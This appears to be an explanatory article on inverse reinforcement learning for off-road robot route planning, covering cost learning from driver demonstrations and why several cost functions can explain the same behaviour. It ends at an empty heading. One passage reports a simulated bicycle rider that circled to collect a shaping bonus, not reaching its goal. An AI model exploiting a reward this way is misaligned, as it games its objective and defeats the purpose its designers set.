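# Identifiability of cost functions learned from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning

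## How does a robot learn a cost function from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each situation, and the algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward. In IRL, the algorithm is given demonstrations, which are recorded routes or sequences of actions by an expert, and searches for a reward function that would explain them. Roboticists usually work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the robot minimises total cost instead of maximising total reward.

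*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the basic difficulty with this inference, which is that more than one reward function usually fits the behaviour. If two functions lead to exactly the same best behaviour, observing that behaviour cannot distinguish them. A cost function is identifiable if the data determine it up to changes that make no difference to the intended use. For example, doubling every cost does not change which route has the lowest total cost. A function is partially identifiable if the data only narrow the choice. More data of the same kind may not help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

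How much this matters depends on what the learned function is for. Skalse and Abate note that learning the wrong preferences is acceptable if the goal is only to imitate the expert and the imitation is accurate, but not if the goal is to learn the expert's real preferences. An off-road robot falls somewhere in between. It doesn't need to explain its driver's behavior, but it will plan routes over ground the driver never saw, where the specific costs it learned start to matter.

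### From sensors to a route

*Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) describes work on Crusher, an unmanned off-road vehicle that can cross steep slopes, ditches, large boulders and dense vegetation. As is common, its software separates perception from planning. The perception system uses camera images and laser scans to describe how tall the objects on each patch of ground are, how dense the vegetation is and whether the material looks solid. The cost function turns each patch's description into one positive number. Applying it to every cell of a grid produces a costmap, which the planning system searches for the route to the goal with the smallest total.

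Crusher had two such maps. Its engineers prepared one in advance from satellite and aerial data, covering the whole area of operation. The software built the other from onboard sensor readings and continuously updated it for the ground nearby. The vehicle combined both into a single costmap and replanned as new readings came in, until it reached the goal.

Early outdoor robots used a cruder link, in which each cell was either passable or impassable. That works in a car park, but natural terrain has a continuum of slopes, ditches, small obstacles and bushes that a vehicle could cross but might do better to avoid, and a two-way split erases the differences among them. Silver and colleagues give the example of Crusher, whose designers had to decide how far the vehicle should travel through dense vegetation to avoid a small ditch. If the ditch counts as impassable, the vehicle should travel any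 distance to avoid it, and if it counts as passable, like the vegetation, the vehicle should not detour even one metre, neither of which is sensible. A graded cost lets the designers set how much vegetation is worth crossing to avoid the ditch.

The probability of crossing safely would not be enough either, because a robot that planned on it alone could only maximise safety and could not accept a slight risk in return for a much shorter trip. Someone would still have to specify how much extra risk is acceptable to save a kilometre.

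People drive well over rough ground but are poor at putting their preferences into numbers, so learning a cost function from demonstrations can take much less work than tuning one by hand. Engineers hand-tuned the onboard perception costs of Crusher, an off-road robot, for more than three years. Version-control logs record 145 changes to the structure of the cost model and more than 300 to its parameters, and Silver and colleagues estimate that the work easily took hundreds of hours. The demonstrations that replaced it covered about 3 km and took a few hours of human time. They also timed both methods on overhead imagery of a 2 km² site. Labelling terrain classes and tuning their costs took an hour, while drawing example routes took twelve minutes. The map learned from the example routes also gave routes closer to the expert's on held-out examples (a mismatch of 0.43 against 0.56, on a scale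 from 0 to 1).

### States, features and the cost of a route

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state after each action, and a reward or cost. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Many versions add a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state.

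Most of this is simpler in route planning, where a state is a grid cell and an action is a move to a neighbouring cell. If every move succeeds, the process is a graph, and a policy for getting from start to goal reduces to a path.

Each cell x has a feature vector F(x), the list of numbers that perception reports for it. In the simplest case the cost of a cell is a weighted sum of its features, w · F(x), and the cost of a route is the sum over its cells:

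cost(route) = Σ w · F(x) = w · f(route)

Here f(route) stands for the feature totals along the route, for example "eight cells of grass, no ditch". The robot only has to learn the weights w. Because the weights apply to features rather than places, the robot can use them on a new map.

### One turn of the learning loop

The learning procedure is simple enough to do on paper. Suppose the direct route to the goal crosses four cells of grass and one of ditch, but the expert drives around the ditch, crossing eight cells of grass. All costs start at 1.

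1. Plan the cheapest route under the current costs.
2. Compare its feature totals with those of the expert's route.
3. Raise the cost of whatever the planned route contains more of, and lower the cost of whatever the expert's route contains more of.
4. Go back to the first step, until the planner reproduces the expert's route.

Initially, the straight route costs 5 and the detour costs 8, so the planner takes the straight route through the ditch. Its route has one more ditch cell and four fewer grass cells than the expert's. With a step size of 0.1, the cost of a ditch cell rises by 0.1 and the cost of a grass cell falls by 0.4.

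| After round | Grass | Ditch | Straight route | Detour | Planner takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | straight route |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | straight route |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | detour |

Two rounds are enough. The ditch now costs as much as six cells of grass, and we call this ratio the relative hazard cost. Any ratio above four would have produced the same detour. The algorithm reached six because of the starting point and step size used here.

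When both routes cross a type of terrain equally often, its cost cancels out of the comparison and does not change. The loop lowers the cost of terrain on the expert's route only until that route has the lowest total cost. It does not test whether each patch is good in itself, so high-cost patches may remain along the route.

### The maximum-margin update

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, turned this loop into a proper optimisation problem. A naive version has an embarrassing solution: set every cost to zero, and all routes, including the expert's, are equally cheap. So they demand that the expert's route win by a margin, and that the margin grow with how different the other route is. A simple measure of difference, the loss, counts the cells on a route that the expert did not visit. For every alternative route the requirement is

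w · f(expert) ≤ w · f(route) − loss(route)

There may be an astronomical number of alternative routes, but the algorithm only needs to check the one with the smallest right-hand side, because if the requirement holds for that route, it holds for all of them. To find it during training, the algorithm subtracts the loss from the costmap, which lowers the cost of every cell off the expert's path, and then runs an ordinary planner. The expert's route must still cost no more than any other route on this altered map. In the ditch example, if the straight route shares no cells with the detour, its loss is 5. The ditch must then cost at least 5 more than four times the grass cost, where previously any cost above four times the grass cost was enough.

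The method looks for the smallest weights that meet these requirements, and tolerates violations at a price. Written for costs, the update is

w ← w + α [ f(planned) − f(expert) − λw ]

where "planned" is the cheapest route on the handicapped map, α is the step size and λ sets how strongly the last term pulls the weights towards zero. Planners such as A* need positive costs, so the algorithm also pushes back any cost that has fallen to zero or below.

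A weighted sum of features is often too blunt, since the cost of a slope may depend on what is growing on it. LEARCH (short for "learning to search") drops the restriction. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, have the algorithm collect the feature vectors along both routes, mark those from the planned route +1 and those from the expert's route −1, and fit an off-the-shelf regression R to the marks. Every cost then changes by a factor:

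C(F) ← C(F) · exp(η R(F))

where η is again a step size. Multiplication keeps the costs positive without any repair. It also allows a few very high costs among many low ones, which Ratliff and colleagues regard as natural for robot planning. The regression carries the correction over to similar-looking cells that neither route touched. In the ditch example, with η at 0.5, no handicap and a regression that separates the two terrains perfectly, the relative hazard cost goes from 1 to 2.7 to 7.4, and there the loop stops. One demonstration has now given two different prices for the same ditch, depending on the arithmetic of the update.

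The 2006 paper by Ratliff and colleagues does not assume that the expert is minimising any cost, since its aim is to reproduce the behaviour. In practice, as Silver and colleagues state, the demonstrations must be at least nearly optimal under some cost function. Human drivers often violate this condition. If a driver swings wide across a uniform field, no positive cost of grass can make that route optimal, because a shorter one crosses the same grass. The update responds by repeatedly lowering the cost of grass, which degrades what was learned from other demonstrations. Silver and colleagues address this by giving the "raise" marks and the "lower" marks equal total weight. In one illustration, this left the cost of grass about 12% higher, and the planner could then match an example that it had previously missed.

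The learned costs also depend on the planner used during learning. Crusher's long-range planner ignored the vehicle's turning limits, while its local planner respected them. When the team learned costs with the long-range planner alone, the vehicle drove faster and more aggressively on the trail, and it made emergency safety stops at twice the rate it had with hand-tuned costs. When the team included the local planner in learning, the rate was not significantly different from the hand-tuned system's. The learned cost of a ditch is therefore the number that makes a particular planner behave like the expert, rather than a physical property of the ditch.

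### The maximum-entropy update

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build the expert's imperfection into the model. They suppose that the expert usually takes cheap routes and occasionally takes dearer ones, with probability

P(route) = exp(−cost(route)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all possible routes, so that the probabilities add up to one. Routes of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost makes a route about 2.7 times less likely. The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy: among all the probability distributions whose average feature totals match the expert's, choose the one that adds no further preferences.

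Learning then means finding the weights that make the recorded routes most probable. The update looks familiar:

w ← w + α [ average f(route) under the model − average f(route) in the demonstrations ]

The algorithm averages over all routes, weighting each by its probability, instead of planning a single route. To compute this average without listing every route, it works backwards from the goal to find the probability of each move in each state, then forwards from the start to find the expected number of visits to each state under the model.

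Take the ditch example at the point where the simple loop stopped, with costs of 1.6 for the detour and 2.0 for the straight route, and suppose that those are the only two routes. The maximum-entropy model gives the detour a probability of just 60%. The expert took it every time, so the update goes on raising the ditch and lowering the grass. (Only an unlimited gap in cost would make the detour certain, which is awkward if the expert never slips.)

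Ziebart and colleagues object that maximum margin planning does badly when no single reward function makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative, which they say happens quite often. They tested their method against it on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips held back from training, the most likely route under their model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for the margin method and 72.4% for a plain estimate of the fastest route. The gain over the margin method is modest, and it comes from a road network where the streets are well described and drivers choose among known segments, so it is not evidence that off-road drivers err in the way the formula requires.

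Skalse and Abate call this kind of assumption a behavioural model. It describes how behaviour arises from the reward function, and every IRL algorithm needs one. Skalse and Abate add that the usual models are far simpler than people, and that this mismatch may cause systematic errors in the inferred reward.

### Copying the driver, or labelling the ground

There are two more obvious ways to use a recorded drive, and it is worth seeing why neither replaces the loop. Suppose the expert passes the ditch on the left, over grass. The same grass grows on the right, where the way round is longer. From this one drive,

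- copying actions gives: "in a scene like this, steer left";
- labelling undriven ground as bad gives: "grass on the left good, ditch bad, grass on the right bad";
- IRL gives: "a ditch costs enough, relative to grass, to justify this detour".

The first lesson fails as soon as the goal moves to the right. It also has to capture the long-term consequences of a move using only a description of the present scene. Ratliff and colleagues tried this approach in their 2006 experiments, with a classifier that predicted the next move. It was correct roughly 70 to 85% of the time and still produced poor routes. Even at 85% per move, the chance of ten correct moves in a row is about one in five if errors are independent.

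The second lesson is inconsistent because identical grass gets both labels, and the hope is that a classifier will average out the noise. LEARCH chooses its negative examples better, as Silver and colleagues explain. It raises costs only where the planner would otherwise have gone, so a patch is penalized when the expert passed up a seemingly lower-cost route through it. The grass on the right isn't penalized, because no sensible plan led there under the current costs.

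Careful labelling by hand does not obviously make the approach work. In the same 2006 experiments, a trainer marked regions of low, medium and high cost. The trainer knew the planner and had already seen the costmaps learned by the margin method. The resulting map looked right but led to significantly worse routes.

Terrain labels also don't record whose preferences they express. In *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2019) trained the same maximum-entropy system on three kinds of demonstration in scenes with "negative obstacles", such as ditches. The demonstrations avoided the obstacles, crossed them only when they blocked the way, or crossed all of them on the road. Each case used 320 scenes and produced a different cost function. The avoiding routes came from real driving, but the researchers drew the crossing routes themselves,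 imagining a more capable vehicle. The experiment shows that the algorithm responds to the expert's choices, but it gives little evidence of how real drivers treat ditches.

Off-road systems still use this loop. Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, combine the maximum-entropy objective with what they call a LEARCH-like procedure. They plan a route on the current costmap, subtract its cell visits from the expert's, and use the difference to correct a neural network. Critics object mainly that the loop solves a planning problem at every iteration and needs a model of the driver. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, avoid the loop by training on 1,130 km of GPS traces from unknown vehicles, counting driven ground as passable and undriven ground as unknown instead of impassable. The traces alone do not constrain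 their traversability map away from the driven tracks, so they add slope, height and surface reflectance from aerial laser scans to help fill in the rest.

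## Which different cost functions explain the same behaviour?

Suppose the data are unlimited, so the learner knows how likely each outcome of every action is and what the expert does in every state. Cao and colleagues note that, for an expert whose choices vary, the learner could get this knowledge by simple counting if every state came up infinitely often. Any ambiguity that remains comes from the problem itself, so more demonstrations cannot remove it.

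For example, a field might have two routes to the goal. The detour crosses 16 ordinary cells, while the direct route crosses 8 ordinary cells and 2 hazard cells. The expert always takes the detour.

### What an optimal expert rules out

If the expert always takes a route with the lowest total cost, the detour cannot cost more than the direct route:

16 × ordinary ≤ 8 × ordinary + 2 × hazard

Costs of 1 for ordinary ground and 4.5 for a hazard satisfy this. So do 1 and 100, 0 and 1, and 0 and 0.

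The general version comes from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They give each state its own reward, so the actions available in a state differ only in where they lead. The expert's action is optimal if the states it leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as the states that any other action leads to. A state's worth is its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow under the expert's policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition as

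(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R lists the rewards of all states, γ is the discount factor, P_π holds the probabilities of each next state under the expert's policy, and P_a holds those for action a. The middle factor equals the infinite sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which turns rewards into worths. The learner can compute everything in the condition except R, so each line is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The reward functions that satisfy all of these inequalities form the compatible set, which the IRL literature usually calls the feasible reward set.

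Because the inequalities are linear, any weighted average of two compatible functions is also compatible. If hazard costs of 5 and 500 both fit, so does every value in between. The all-zero function is always compatible, and Ratliff and colleagues introduced their margin to rule it out. Amin and Singh point out that further experiments never remove it, because an indifferent driver could behave like any other driver in every environment. Ng and Russell call the size of the compatible set a key issue and suggest heuristics for choosing one member, but a heuristic adds a preference that does not come from the observed behaviour.

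Here is what some changes to the costs do in the example field.

| Costs | Detour | Direct route | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary 1, hazard 4.5 | 16 | 17 | detour |
| all costs doubled | 32 | 34 | detour |
| hazard raised to 100 | 16 | 208 | detour |
| all costs zero | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 1 added to every cell | 32 | 27 | direct route |

### Scaling and constant shifts

Multiplying every cost by the same positive number only changes the units, so the relative hazard cost stays at 4.5.

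Much of the theory also treats adding the same amount to every cell's cost as harmless. Amin and Singh prove that a constant shift never changes the optimal policy, but only for discounted problems that never end. In such a problem with a discount factor of 0.9, an extra cost of 1 per step adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, to the total cost of every policy, so their ranking stays the same.

If the vehicle stops at its goal, however, adding a constant to every cell's cost can change its route. The detour incurs the extra cost 16 times and the direct route only 10 times. The detour's total was lower by just 1, so adding more than one sixth per cell reverses the choice. Adding 1 raises costs of 1 and 4.5 to 2 and 5.5, which reduces the relative hazard cost from 4.5 to 2.75. An engineer who adds a constant to a whole costmap to remove zeros therefore lowers the relative cost of hazards, perhaps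 unintentionally. The shift would be harmless only if the vehicle kept incurring the added cost at the goal forever.

### Moving costs along the route

If the detour passes through a clearing, we can add 0.5 to the cost of the move into it and subtract 0.5 from the cost of the move out. The detour's total cost is still 16, so the choice of route doesn't change, even though two of the moves now have different costs.

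Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe all the changes of this kind. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the cost of each step. Without discounting (γ = 1), these additions sum to Φ(goal) − Φ(start) along any route between those two points, just as the net height gained on a hike depends only on the heights of its two ends.

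With discounting, the additions no longer cancel so neatly, but the ranking of actions survives. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the short proof. Let Q(s, a) be the best total reward available after taking action a in state s. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q, and the result is the same equation for the shaped rewards. The new total is therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best one remains the best. The same identity holds for policies that are not optimal, which means that a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the idea informally: raising the reward now and lowering it in the next period makes no difference in the long run.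 (The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.)

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the potential to be zero at terminal states, because otherwise it can change which route is chosen. For example, if the vehicle may finish at either of two depots, a potential of 5 at one of them makes every route to that depot look better by 5. The rule also explains the trouble with constant shifts. In a discounted problem that never ends, adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential −c/(1 − γ). A terminal state rules out this constant potential because the potential must be zero there.

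Other bonuses do change behaviour. In Klassen's example, a bicycle loses 1 per move and earns 100 at the goal. A bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, with no matching penalty for moves back, makes it better to ride in circles than to arrive. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated rider did this in 1998, circling the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Ng, Harada and Russell prove that potential shaping and positive scaling are the only changes guaranteed to preserve optimal policies when nothing more is known about the environment.

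For one known environment, though, the set of compatible cost functions is much larger. The hazard cost of 100 in the table is neither a rescaling nor a shaping of 4.5, yet it leads to the same detour. Skalse and colleagues describe the full set. Any function Ψ can serve as the new value of each state, provided the rewards are set so that each optimal action yields exactly Ψ(s) and every other action yields less. The shortfall can be any size because an optimal expert's behaviour shows only which actions are worse.

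A costmap allows less shaping because it gives each cell one cost however the vehicle enters it, but some may remain possible. For example, the cells of a grid without diagonal moves can be coloured like a chessboard, with 0.2 added to the cost of every black cell and subtracted from the cost of every white one. Two routes with the same ends can differ in length only by an even number of cells, half of them black and half white, so the difference between their total costs stays the same. Cao and colleagues use the same kind of alternation to prove that rewards in such periodic environments are not identifiable. The chessboard change no longer works if the vehicle can move diagonally, or if costs depend on terrain features, since grass must then cost the same on both colours.

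### Chance outcomes and unvisited ground

When an action can have several outcomes, the behaviour of an expert who cares about average cost does not reveal the cost of each outcome. Suppose a vehicle slips on a slope half of the time. Costs of 2 for a clean climb and 10 for a slip average 6, as do costs of 0 and 12, so both pairs explain the same behaviour. On wet ground, where the vehicle slips nine times in ten, the averages become 9.2 and 10.8. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, and they prove that it can give the learned reward any average for actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. Skalse and Abate show that even a small change in those probabilities allows the largest possible error on their scale. This is a worst case over all compatible reward functions, and it requires rewards that depend on the outcome of each move. S′-redistribution cannot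 alter a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

The driver cannot reach ground beyond a river without a bridge, so the learner can assign it any cost without changing the driver's choices. The driver could have entered a marsh beside the detour but did not. Skalse and colleagues show that, with an optimal expert, rewards in such places can vary greatly but not arbitrarily. For example, the learner can assign a very low cost to the middle of the marsh only if it makes the cost of the edge high enough that cutting through is still no better than the detour. The cost of the whole marsh, however, can be arbitrarily high.

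An expert who occasionally tries every action will eventually visit every reachable state, so with unlimited data only the unreachable states go unobserved. A few hours of careful driving will be more like demonstrations from an optimal expert, because the driver will probably never have entered some reachable places, such as a marsh.

### What an expert's mistakes reveal

Real drivers vary their choices, and this variation reveals more about their costs than perfect driving would. Cao and colleagues study an expert who maximises total reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. The bonus in each state is λ times the entropy of the expert's choice of action. The entropy is zero if the expert always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. This model is related to the maximum-entropy model of routes, but it describes the choice at each step.

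Let r(s,a) be the reward for action a in state s, v(s) the total value of being in s, and Q(s,a) the value of taking a there and then carrying on:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)]

E averages over the possible next states s′. For this expert, the best choice probabilities are

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s)) / λ), where v(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a) / λ)

The expression for v(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms of the first formula gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s). Putting in the definition of Q and rearranging gives

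r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

The learner can observe π and knows γ and the transition probabilities. Assume for now that it also knows λ. It does not know v, and Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function at all. To check this, pick a v, define r by the formula, and work out the value of state s. Each action contributes exp((r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)])/λ), which equals π(a|s) · exp(v(s)/λ). The probabilities add up to one, so the sum over actions is exp(v(s)/λ), and the value of s is v(s), as chosen. (They also show that no other value function fits this reward when γ is below 1.)

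Suppose that an expert at a fork goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. If v is zero everywhere, the formula gives a cost of 0.51 for going left and 0.92 for going right. Now let v be 10 where the right-hand track ends. The cost of going right rises to 9.92, and every action available at the end of that track gains 10 in reward. Both cost functions produce the same 60–40 split, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether going right has a low cost or a high cost offset by a later reward.

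The undetermined part of the reward, v(s) − γE[v(s′)], is potential shaping with Φ = −v, which leaves one free number per state. For example, a map with 1,000 cells and four moves per cell has 4,000 rewards. The choice probabilities give only 3,000 independent numbers, because the four in each cell must add up to one, so 1,000 remain free. Skalse and colleagues reach the same result for a Boltzmann-rational expert, who also chooses better actions exponentially more often but values each action as if all later choices will be optimal. When rewards may depend on chance outcomes, the expert's choices also leave S′-redistribution undetermined.

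If λ is known, rescaling the rewards changes the predicted behaviour. Doubling them all, for example, would turn the 60–40 split into 69–31. How often the expert makes a mistake therefore shows how far that choice falls short of the best one, which an optimal expert's behaviour leaves undetermined.

The gain depends heavily on the exponential formula and on having enough data to measure rare choices. An action that the expert takes once in 1,000 visits and one taken once in 10,000 visits differ by 2.3λ in the formula, and telling them apart would take many thousands of visits to the same state. For an action that the expert never takes, the formula requires the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Drivers seldom choose to enter serious hazards, so this source of information is weakest for the costs of those hazards.

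### Which ambiguities matter

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability covers the all-zero reward, changes of scale and constant shifts, which no experiment in their setting can remove. They consider it mostly superficial and handle it by rescaling every non-constant reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1), which describes the same incentives in different units. Experimental unidentifiability covers functions that agree on the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment, such as hazard costs of 4.5 and 100. A learner who can choose suitable environments can remove this second kind.

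Rescaling costs so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 is sure to preserve behaviour only in problems that never end. Route planning ends when the vehicle reaches its destination. If terrain costs of 1 and 4.5 were rescaled to 0 and 1, crossing ordinary ground would cost nothing, and the vehicle would drive any distance to avoid a single hazard cell.

Skalse and colleagues give a precise test of whether an ambiguity matters for the intended use. Let f be the function that turns a reward R into the data, such as an expert's policy, and let g turn R into whatever the user needs. The data are sufficient if

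f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For data to be sufficient for a given purpose, all reward functions that fit the data equally well must give the same answer when used for that purpose. Checking this does not require finding the true reward first.

If the user only needs an optimal policy for the same field, an optimal expert's policy is sufficient, provided that the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time. This condition rules out the all-zero cost, because every action would then be optimal and the expert would have to take them all. Skalse and Abate prove that without this condition, the data do not determine which policies are optimal. A planner that learned zero costs could then drive straight through the hazard.

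Ranking the other routes requires more information than identifying the best one. If the field also has a third route of 20 ordinary cells, the second-best route depends on the cost of a hazard cell. At 4.5, it is the direct route, with a total cost of 17. At 100, it is the 20-cell route. The expert takes the same detour in both cases. The ranking matters for any planner that may miss the best route, so Skalse and colleagues suggest preserving the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour determines the ranking only in marginal cases.

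Transferring a cost function to a new environment is even more demanding. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that the set of cost functions compatible with the demonstrations is unbounded for both optimal and noisy experts, and that its members can lead to different policies in the new environment. Under Amin and Singh's distinction, the wrong hazard cost may cause problems there, but a different choice of units does not.

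### When the expert's rationality is unknown

So far we have assumed that the learner knows λ, which measures how loosely the expert follows the rewards, but in practice nobody does. The choice probabilities depend only on the values multiplied by 1/λ, the expert's rationality. The 60–40 split at the fork therefore fits both a driver who sees a difference in value of 0.4 between the tracks and another who is one tenth as rational but sees a difference of 4.

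Skalse and Abate show that a wrong value of λ only rescales the learned reward, which leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. The error is therefore less serious for route choice than it may seem. It becomes a problem if someone combines the learned costs with a number from elsewhere, such as the price of fuel, because the learned costs then need real units.

Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner, where the planner is whatever process turns the rewards into actions, with all its biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The driver who avoids the ditch could be any of these:

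- a competent driver who dislikes ditches;
- a driver who loves ditches and reliably picks the worst action for getting into one;
- a driver who wants nothing and simply drives this way;
- a driver who never thinks ahead and finds each of these particular movements rewarding in itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not justify choosing the competent driver, even though most people would dismiss the others as contrived. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any such program also yields the policy with one extra instruction, which runs the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The driver who wants nothing is barely more complex than the policy, because the planner just outputs the policy. The driver who finds each movement rewarding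 is also barely more complex. Turning the competent driver into the ditch-lover takes two minus signs, one on the reward and one in the planner.

These arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the contrived ones because it must include the size and pattern of each human bias. The ditch-lover example doesn't depend on this conjecture, because if an explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple, we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one. Watching the driver in more environments doesn't necessarily help either, because both explanations can still predict the same actions.

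The result is a good argument against learning preferences and rationality together from behaviour without other assumptions, but a much weaker one against IRL with a cooperative driver about whom much is known. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people want or how well they plan. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives and mistakes.

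The assumption can be as weak as this: in every state, the expert takes the best actions more often than any others, and takes every action at least occasionally. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner who wrongly models such an expert as Boltzmann-rational still recovers a reward function with the right optimal policies. The expert's mistakes do not have to follow the exponential formula, so the driver may be careful near ditches and careless on grass. The assumption does rule out a driver who likes ditches, because that driver usually takes the worst action by its own reward function.

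This assumption guarantees the best policy in the environment where the learner observed the expert, but not the size of the differences between actions. Skalse and Abate show that the guarantee fails if the learner has the wrong discount factor. The assumption also has to hold in every state. A driver who mistakes shadows for ditches will usually swerve around them, so at each shadow the most common action is not the best one. IRL will then assign a high cost to shadows. More recordings of the same driver will only increase the confidence of that estimate, so correcting it requires already knowing that shadows are harmless.

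## Why do safe routes leave the cost of a hazard open?

Suppose the hazard in the example field is rock. The direct route crosses 8 ordinary cells and 2 rock cells, the detour crosses 16 ordinary cells, and the driver takes the detour. Let an ordinary cell cost 1, which only fixes the unit. The cost of a rock cell is then the relative hazard cost, h. If the driver chose the cheaper route,

16 ≤ 8 + 2h, so h ≥ 4

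The recording contains no other information about h. A driver who mildly dislikes rock takes the same 16-cell detour as one who would drive almost any distance to avoid it.

On a new map, the robot has the same direct route, but the way round is 60 cells long. The planner crosses the rock if 8 + 2h is less than 60, that is, if h is below 26.

| h | Cost of direct route | Choice with a 16-cell detour | Choice with a 60-cell detour |
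|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | detour | crosses the rock |
| 25 | 58 | detour | crosses the rock |
| 27 | 62 | detour | detour |
| 100 | 208 | detour | detour |

Rock costs of 5 and 100 fit the demonstration equally well but lead the robot to take different routes on the new map. If rock really costs 100 and the robot has learned 5, it takes a route with a true cost of 208 instead of the 60-cell route, which costs 60. If the robot has learned 100 and the true cost is 5, it takes the 60-cell route, although the other route costs only 18.

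More recordings of the first field only repeat the same inequality. Longer detours help a little. If a driver avoids k rock cells by driving D ordinary cells, and the direct route has n ordinary cells besides the rock, then

h ≥ (D − n) / k

A 30-cell detour around the same two rock cells gives h ≥ 11. This makes the earlier bound of h ≥ 4 redundant, since only the largest lower bound in the data matters. The new map requires h ≥ 26, which the data can establish only if they include a 60-cell detour around this rock or something equivalent.

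Recorded detours can't set an upper bound on h, no matter how many there are. None of the recorded routes crosses rock, so raising h doesn't change their costs and only increases the costs of alternatives that cross rock. A recorded route that had the lowest cost therefore still has it. If h = 5 fits a set of such recordings, every larger value fits too.

Assuming an imperfect driver only partly solves this problem. Under the maximum-entropy model, with these two routes as the only options, the driver takes the detour 88% of the time if h is 5 and 99.9994% of the time if h is 10. At h = 5, the chance of twenty detours in a row is only about 8%, so repeated detours are evidence against low values. But the predicted share of detours never falls as h rises, so they are not evidence against high values, and telling 10 from 100 would take more drives than anyone will collect.

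### Terrain that drivers sometimes cross

Bushes are easier to price because drivers sometimes go round them and sometimes push through. Replace the two rock cells on the direct route with bushes, each costing b. When the way round is 12 cells long, the driver takes it:

12 ≤ 8 + 2b, so b ≥ 2

When the way round is 16 cells long, the driver goes through the bushes:

8 + 2b ≤ 16, so b ≤ 4

Two drives have narrowed b to between 2 and 4. This is now enough to decide the map with the 60-cell detour, where the robot should cross the bushes because crossing costs between 12 and 16. The better route is uncertain only when the detour is between 12 and 16 cells long, and a wrong choice there wastes at most the equivalent of 4 ordinary cells.

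A crossing is informative only if the driver could have gone round, and the longer the way round, the looser the upper bound on b. If the driver pushes through two bush cells to avoid a 500-cell detour, b could be anything up to 246. If bushes fill the valley from side to side, the crossing gives no bound, since every route to the goal includes them. If the driver goes through two bush cells to avoid two rock cells, with everything else equal, then b ≤ h, but h has no upper bound, so this doesn't give b one either.

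Example routes can also set an upper bound by accident. Silver and colleagues show a case in which some routes ran slightly too close to trees, which kept the learned cost of trees so low that the planner could not reproduce one of those same routes. The team then let the algorithm shift each example route within a narrow corridor before learning from it. This moved the routes clear of the trees and made their learned cost about three times as high. The same shifting would presumably erase a deliberate crossing of rough ground if the patch were narrower than the corridor.

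### The general rule

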